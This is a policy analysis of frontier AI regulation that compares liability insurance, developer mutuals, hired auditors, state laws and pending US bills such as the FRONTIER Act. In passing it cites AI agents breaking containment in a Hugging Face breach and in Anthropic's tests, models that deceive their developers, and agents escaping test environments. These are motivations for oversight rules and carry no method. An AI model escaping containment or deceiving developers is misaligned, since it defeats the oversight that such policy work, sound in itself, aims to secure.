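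Price is a particular problem for smaller developers. At a premium of 6% to 10% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million. Tarn would pay 6% to 10% of its revenue, while a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay less than half of one per cent. Trout suggests that if a mandate did cover smaller developers, the required coverage could rise with their activity. That would help, although a small company with a very capable model can do as much damage as a large one. Requiring less coverage from small developers is therefore in effect a subsidy, which lawmakers might reasonably accept for the sake of competition.

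### Insurers or hired auditors

Private inspection is an alternative to insurance. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, known as independent verification organisations, to check how they manage risk. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that auditors who depend on developers for repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities could similarly choose their credit-rating agency, and the agencies competed by giving generous ratings.

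Weil wants insurers to check developers, because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay for the harm. His main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers supported its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down and wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are also the people it might burn. Frontier models can harm people who never bought or used them, so customers put less pressure on developers to be safe.

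The argument is persuasive for moderate losses. Weil concedes that it fails for the largest ones, because an insurer with $2 billion at stake loses no more in a $13 trillion disaster than in a $2 billion one. The insurer therefore has little reason to charge more for a risk that is extreme but very improbable. Weil proposes making insurers publish their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of any risk the premium does not reflect.

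He also argues that the same precautions often prevent both kinds of disaster. Stronger containment would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and it might later stop a far more dangerous model. The argument is plausible for containment and for securing model weights, but less convincing for biology filters, because attempts to make a weapon rarely cause the moderate, insurable losses that would give an insurer a reason to care about the filter.

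Weil has a good answer to the worry that AI changes too fast for insurance. Commercial policies usually run for a year and cover a company's operations as a whole. The insurer would reassess a developer that started a new frontier training run or decided to publish a model's weights, but not one that made minor updates. High premiums trouble Weil less than they trouble Trout. If a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford cover, he writes, the system is working. That would be true if premiums reflected danger, but if they mostly reflect uncertainty, a careful newcomer could pay more than a careless company that insurers know well.

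### An insurer that developers own

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. Dattani and his co-authors think ordinary lawsuits are a poor substitute because most end in settlements that lawyers draft, without any expert investigation of what went wrong.

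*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, uses the example of a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. By their account, the mutual spread good practice in preventing fires and encouraged people to build in brick. The three have a commercial interest in the subject, since Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Trout's research on insurance came before that job, and the company did not pay for it.

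A mutual has advantages over an outside insurer. Its members employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and they could lend it engineers. They also pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to complain about a careless member. Members of a similar mutual for nuclear companies must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. In one case, when a utility did not heed the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the public regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

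Nuclear operators had reasons to cooperate that AI developers may lack. They mostly did not compete for the same customers, and one bad accident could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers would be disclosing incidents to direct rivals, and might withhold anything that revealed how their models work. Five companies are also too few to spread risk well, especially if one newly discovered flaw affects all their models. The founding members could set lenient standards for themselves or overly strict ones for newcomers. A government that relied on a mutual would have to approve its standards and ensure that new members could join on fair terms.

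Shared residual liability would give developers the same reason to watch one another, with much more money at stake. Friedman would normally make the others pay only after the company at fault has exhausted its own funds, so that company would still have as much to lose. This deals with moral hazard better than ordinary insurance does. The weakness is that the bill would be divided according to computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size, so a developer that installed a better biology filter would owe just as much. To reward care, the formula would have to include test results or audits. A careful small developer could also go bankrupt because of a rival it had no power to control.

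### The loss that remains

Private money will run out in a large enough disaster, however lawmakers combine these arrangements. The $16 trillion estimate for Covid-19's cost to the United States is about 1,000 times what the nuclear scheme could pay. Some of the proposals therefore rely on the government to help cover the largest losses. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes requiring developers to carry private insurance, with an industry pool to absorb recurring smaller losses and federal backing for the insurance in extreme events. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar arrangement, in stages. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act already makes the government share the cost of large terrorist attacks, with total payouts limited to $100 billion a year.

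A government guarantee would compensate people whom no insurer could, but it could also encourage developers to be reckless. If the guarantee is free, taxpayers bear the risk while the developers' shareholders keep the profits. A flat charge does not solve this, because careful developers pay the same rate as careless ones. The federal fund for oil spills has this problem, since most of its income comes from a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout accepts such a fund only alongside strict regulation.

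The government could instead charge each developer for the risk its models pose. On the earlier figures, a developer with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing the $13 trillion disaster would owe about $13 billion a year, and a safeguard that removed a fifth of the risk would save it $2.6 billion. No private premium would give a developer as strong a reason to prevent the worst disasters. But the charge would depend on officials' estimate of the risk, and if they put the chance at 1 in 100,000, it would fall to $130 million. Officials would have to defend their estimate with the same scarce evidence that has made insurers reluctant to sell cover, against companies with billions of dollars at stake.

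## How laws and bills treat the three requirements

None of the frontier AI laws passed so far requires a developer to prove that it could pay for a catastrophe. Legislators have concentrated on biological and cyber risks, and have mostly required developers to describe their precautions and report serious incidents. Several proposals in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would put a version of Posner's reasoning into law by judging a developer's safeguards according to whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe.

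### The rules already adopted

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, and New York has begun registering developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025 and is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act, which others must do some other way.

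| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risk | Publish and follow a policy for managing it | As in California | As in California | Keep the risk "acceptable" |
| Security of weights | Describe protections for unreleased weights | As in California | As in California | "Adequate" protection for models and hardware |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report to the state | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
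| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Proof of ability to pay | None | None | None | None |

In the three states, the duties to publish a policy and to report incidents only require disclosure. The duty to follow the policy is substantive, but the developer decides what the policy contains. Illinois's audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls a first among state laws, should make it harder for a developer to violate its policy unnoticed, but they will do less about a policy that is weak.

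The European duties are more substantive. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes the requirement that signatories take precautions throughout a model's life "to ensure systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". A developer still proposes its own definition of "acceptable", but must justify it to the EU's AI Office. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also encourages developers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", which a filter that turned away most vaccine researchers would probably do.

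The penalties differ even more than the duties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for the same company. That fine gives a large developer little reason to comply, though it has other reasons, including its reputation and the risk that victims' lawyers could use a violation against it.

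California's definition of an incident also leaves a security gap, because a developer must report the theft of its weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a thief copied Tarn's model in March and used it to hurt people in December, Tarn might not have to report the theft until December, when a warning would be far less useful. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it, unless the agents' behaviour met a separate test for models that deceive their developers.

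### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among the sponsors who proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In the July text, a developer's duties grow with its size:

- Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
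- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety policy that meets federal minimum requirements, register with the department, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the policy. Every three months or so, it must report the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.
- A very large developer must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which has to report on its safeguards at least every six months.

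The bill closes the gap in California's definition. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The bill has no specific rule for biology filters and sets no required security level. A large developer would have to explain how it secures its unreleased weights, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would decide how much the explanation must contain. The bill does not require insurance, a bond or any other proof that a developer could pay.

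The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. This makes sense for revenue, because inflation would gradually push smaller companies over a fixed threshold, but it is a mistake for compute. Better methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations each year, so a model trained in 2029 might be as dangerous as today's best and still fall below the threshold.

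The bill's strongest provision is an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would usually last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Violating an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring ten years in prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

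By late August another sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since published a revised version of the bill. Obernolte is still in talks with her but has not put his name to it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

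### Other proposals

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 sets a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations and would cover developers above it that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. It goes beyond disclosure on security by requiring developers to maintain a programme that can withstand attacks by outsiders and insiders, hire people to try to break in, and tell the government which categories of weakness they found. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, so they would not be trivial for large companies.

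Anthropic gives legislators several options for stopping a dangerous model but does not recommend one. Under the broadest option, an agency could act if a developer's own assessment or an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. To prevent abuse, the law might require the agency to go to court first or bar it from acting on its own estimate of the risk. The draft bill that Anthropic took to legislators in the autumn seems narrower. Ghaffary (2026), citing Politico in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reports that the bill would let the government block a release that posed an imminent risk of harm above the usual 50-person or $1 billion threshold. Anthropic would not tell her how widely it had circulated the bill.

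The company has an obvious interest in rules that would be harder for its competitors to meet. Its definition of an incident is also convenient, because loss of control would count only if it caused death or injury. The break-ins during Anthropic's own tests would probably not have qualified on that ground.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline for governing frontier AI on 7 October. The standards agency NIST would write measurable safety standards covering dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and agents that escape from test environments. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Open-weight models would have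 specialised standards.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short document with no named author, proposes a government scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level, and federal examiners who would work inside the leading companies. Under the proposal, makers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could be liable if they concealed or recklessly ignored serious risks. The scale is based on the levels that officials use for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. The comparison has limits, because a nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure. Nobody has an equally good measure of an AI model's danger, as the disagreement over virology tests and laboratory trials shows.

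Two more bills appeared around the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block unacceptably dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

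| Proposal | Whom or what it would cover | Main power over a dangerous model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Suspension for imminent risk | Introduced in the House; revised version published |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Developers above 10^25 operations that also pass a revenue or spending test | Several options; the draft bill covers imminent risk | Presented to legislators |
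| Cantwell's framework | Models that could cause catastrophic harm | No release before an independent audit | Outline |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Companies developing the most advanced models | Safeguards set by hazard level, with examiners on site | Outline without a named author |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Government approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
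| SAFE AI Act | Advanced models | Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft |

### When benefits must outweigh risks

The FRONTIER Act's central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July text defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Verification organisations would apply the standard to very large developers. However dangerous its model, Tarn, with $2 billion in annual revenue, would be covered only if it had also spent $10 billion on AI over three years.

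Suppose a very large developer's model brings the public $50 billion in benefits a year by speeding up drug research and saving people time. It also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to the million-death disaster in the earlier example, an expected loss of $13 billion a year. The benefits are almost four times the expected loss, so the safeguards are acceptable.

Suppose a better safeguard would cost $500 million a year and remove a fifth of the risk. It would save an expected $2.6 billion, so the developer ought to buy it. But the standard gives no clear basis for requiring it, because the model has already passed. On these figures, the model would keep passing until the yearly chance of a million deaths reached 1 in 260. The standard permits more danger from more useful models, even when that danger could be removed cheaply.

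Parson found a similar ambiguity in Judge Hand's formula, and the FRONTIER definition appears to resolve it the wrong way, by comparing total benefits with total risk. That comparison is right for deciding whether to release a model at all, but to choose safeguards, a verifier needs to know how much each additional one would cost and how much risk it would remove. A sound rule would require a developer to adopt every safeguard worth its cost, and then allow release only if the model's benefits exceeded the remaining risk.

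In September, senators discussed something closer to the second test. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they considered letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were meeting a duty of care, meaning that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer that left out a $500 million safeguard worth $2.6 billion would struggle to show that its precautions were reasonable.

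Whether the model passes the FRONTIER standard also depends on what the verifier compares it with. If customers could get 80% of the same benefits from a rival's model, releasing this one would add only $10 billion a year, and it would fail because the expected loss is $13 billion. The bill's choices about what to count all favour release. It sets no baseline for benefits and counts every benefit, however small. For risks, it sets at least a partial baseline by excluding information that people could find in much the same form without AI, and it also excludes harm below the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds.

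Very improbable disasters might never enter the comparison. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", and a developer could argue that a 1 in 10 million chance of a disaster that would kill everyone alive is not material. However, the requirement to consider both probability and magnitude suggests that such a risk should count.

### Who could make the finding

Under the July text, the verification organisation would make the judgement first. Its staff would presumably be good at testing filters and looking for security holes, but they would also need to estimate what a model contributes to medicine and the economy, and the chance of an event that has never happened. One verifier might put the yearly chance of the million-death disaster at 0.005% and another at 1%, a gap no wider than the one among forecasters of human-caused epidemics. The expected loss would then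 be $650 million or $130 billion, so the $50 billion model could pass easily or fail badly depending on the verifier.

Most of the information about benefits would come from the developer, which would want to make them look large. Two verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions because one valued a life at $7 million and the other at $13 million. The Under Secretary, who can set minimum requirements for assessments, could reduce this problem by, for instance, fixing the value of a life and the baseline for benefits. It would be better still for verifiers to report what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up, and for officials who answer to elected politicians to decide how much danger the public must accept in return for the benefits.

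A failing grade would also not by itself require a developer to improve its safeguards. The developer would have to describe how it planned to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the government would receive the verifier's opinion of that plan. The bill sets fines for refusing to hire a verifier, withholding access or failing to respond, but not for having inadequate safeguards. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but otherwise the government's main way to force a change would be the emergency power.

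### Fixed standards and emergency powers

A fixed standard, such as the ones NIST would write under Cantwell's framework, applies regardless of how useful the model is. If the standard capped the yearly chance of the million-death disaster at 1 in 100,000, the developer in the example would have to remove 99% of the risk. If that required withdrawing the model, the public would give up $50 billion a year in benefits to avoid an expected loss of $13 billion. That is a bad trade for anyone who accepts the estimates and is not especially averse to catastrophe.

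No inspector can measure a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, so a workable standard would set requirements for things people can test, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks. Setting these requirements doesn't involve estimating the value of AI's possible benefits, such as a cure for cancer. Cantwell's outline calls for regular updates to keep the standards from becoming obsolete, though NIST would need enough staff to make them.

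A power limited to imminent risk avoids most of these calculations, but it may not cover a steady danger. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that definition covers a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, because the risk is present today. A court would probably expect more, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add nothing. Evidence that a terrorist group had got past a model's biology filter would make a stronger case. But by then the government might have only days to act, and an order could not help if the group had already learned what it needed.

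The emergency power is therefore useful as a last resort, but it is a poor substitute for rules about ordinary safeguards, because most of the risk in the worked examples comes from years when nothing unusual seems to be happening.

### Federal override of state law

Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, which lawyers call preemption. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Senate's September draft would also have overridden them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December, the three leading bills (the revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE) all left stronger state laws in place, a shift that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable.

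Supporters of an override want to spare developers a patchwork of state rules. So far there are only three state laws, and they have much the same structure. A company could meet most of their requirements by reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires. The argument for an override would be much stronger if thirty states had laws with different definitions and required tests. A national rule would also protect people in states that have no law, though Congress can pass such a rule without stopping states from going further.

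Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in September for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. Anthropic takes a position in between. It would accept a federal override of state law only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and only for the specific functions that Congress had taken on. Compliance would not shield a developer from liability under state law.

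The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state law more narrowly than many descriptions suggest. It would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. State attorneys general could still have received federal incident reports and sued over violations of the reporting rules. Laws that apply to businesses generally, including ordinary negligence law, would have remained in force.

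Financial responsibility is not among the three areas, so a state could apparently still have required Tarn to carry a $2 billion insurance policy. But if the state also ordered the insurer to inspect Tarn's safeguards, Tarn could have argued that the inspection was outside auditing and therefore forbidden. If that argument succeeded, the insurance would still have provided compensation, but the override would have removed one of the main ways it might prevent a disaster. Similarly, a state could perhaps have required a 99% filter but not an independent test of it.

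Another risk is that a court strikes down the federal disclosure rules, for example on free-speech grounds, but leaves the override in place. The July text does not prevent this. Adding a sentence that ends the override if the federal duties were struck down would solve the problem.

### Compliance costs and competition with China

The FRONTIER Act would require substantial paperwork, but the companies that have to do most of it could afford it. A very large developer spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If it paid $8 million a year for a verification team of 20 people and $12 million for 30 compliance staff of its own, the total of $20 million would be 0.6% of its AI spending.

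A company that had only just become "large" might have spent $1 billion over three years and brought in $50 million in revenue. If its annual audit and safety policy cost $3 million a year, that would be about 18% of its revenue but less than 1% of its spending. The share of spending is the better guide to whether the company could cope, because it relies on investors' money. These costs are invented, and real estimates could differ as widely as those for the Commerce Department's earlier reporting rule.

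Delaying a release could cost far more than the paperwork. Each week without the $50 billion model costs the public nearly $1 billion, minus the value of whatever it can get from older models, so an audit that held up the release for three weeks could cost almost $3 billion. With an expected loss of $13 billion a year, the audit would have to remove up to 22% of one year's risk to be worthwhile. Cantwell's framework and the MONITOR Act require a check before release, so they would have to meet this demanding standard. The FRONTIER Act's assessments continue while the model is in use, which avoids most of the cost of delay, but they might reveal a serious problem only after the public has access.

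Obernolte presents his bill as a way to protect Americans while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Critics of regulation worry that it would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Spending 0.6% more would hardly affect the race, but a delay might. AISI found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A three-week delay would equal between a tenth and a fifth of that lead.

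But the loss should not grow with every release. If each American model came out three weeks late, the lead would shrink by three weeks in total, however many models were released. The loss could grow if a rule also stopped developers from using new models in their own research, because they use each generation to help build the next. Proposals that cover internal use therefore need more care, even though the Hugging Face breach showed why internal use matters.

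Some of the duties would help American companies stay ahead. Protecting weights makes it harder for a rival state to catch up by stealing them. Anthropic's framework would also create channels for developers to warn one another about distillation. The FRONTIER Act would cover a Chinese developer that did business with Americans, although the government would have little power over a company with no American staff or property.

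### Weak verification

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends California's approach as a way out of the dilemma between acting on limited evidence and waiting too long. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The evidence can then guide stricter laws. John Bailey at the American Enterprise Institute makes a similar case for starting with transparency, but the Carnegie report puts more weight on checking.

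The checking is the weaker part so far. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 requires no outside audit, and its narrow definition of an incident excludes some of the most informative events from the state's records. A law intended to produce evidence should at least have required developers to report stolen weights and escaped models.

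The FRONTIER Act would require more checking, but it would give verification organisations mixed incentives. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Yet the developer would choose and hire it, which is the arrangement Weil compares to the credit-rating agencies. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Anyone suing over a death or serious injury would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, but with this much, a careless verifier would risk losing little besides its licence.

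The government office that licenses verifiers would also be short of money. The July text provides only registration fees for running the register, although the Under Secretary would also have to license verifiers, read incident reports and review the rules every year. Examiners working inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act and the unsigned November framework propose, would see more than an office that reads reports. But they would be expensive, hard to recruit at government salaries, and at risk of growing too close to the people they examine.

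If the FRONTIER Act became law in July 2027, the rules for verifiers would be due around the end of that year. If the first verifier with capacity to take on a developer got its licence in March 2028, very large developers would have until March 2029 to hire one. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has set a much earlier deadline, 31 December 2026, for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.
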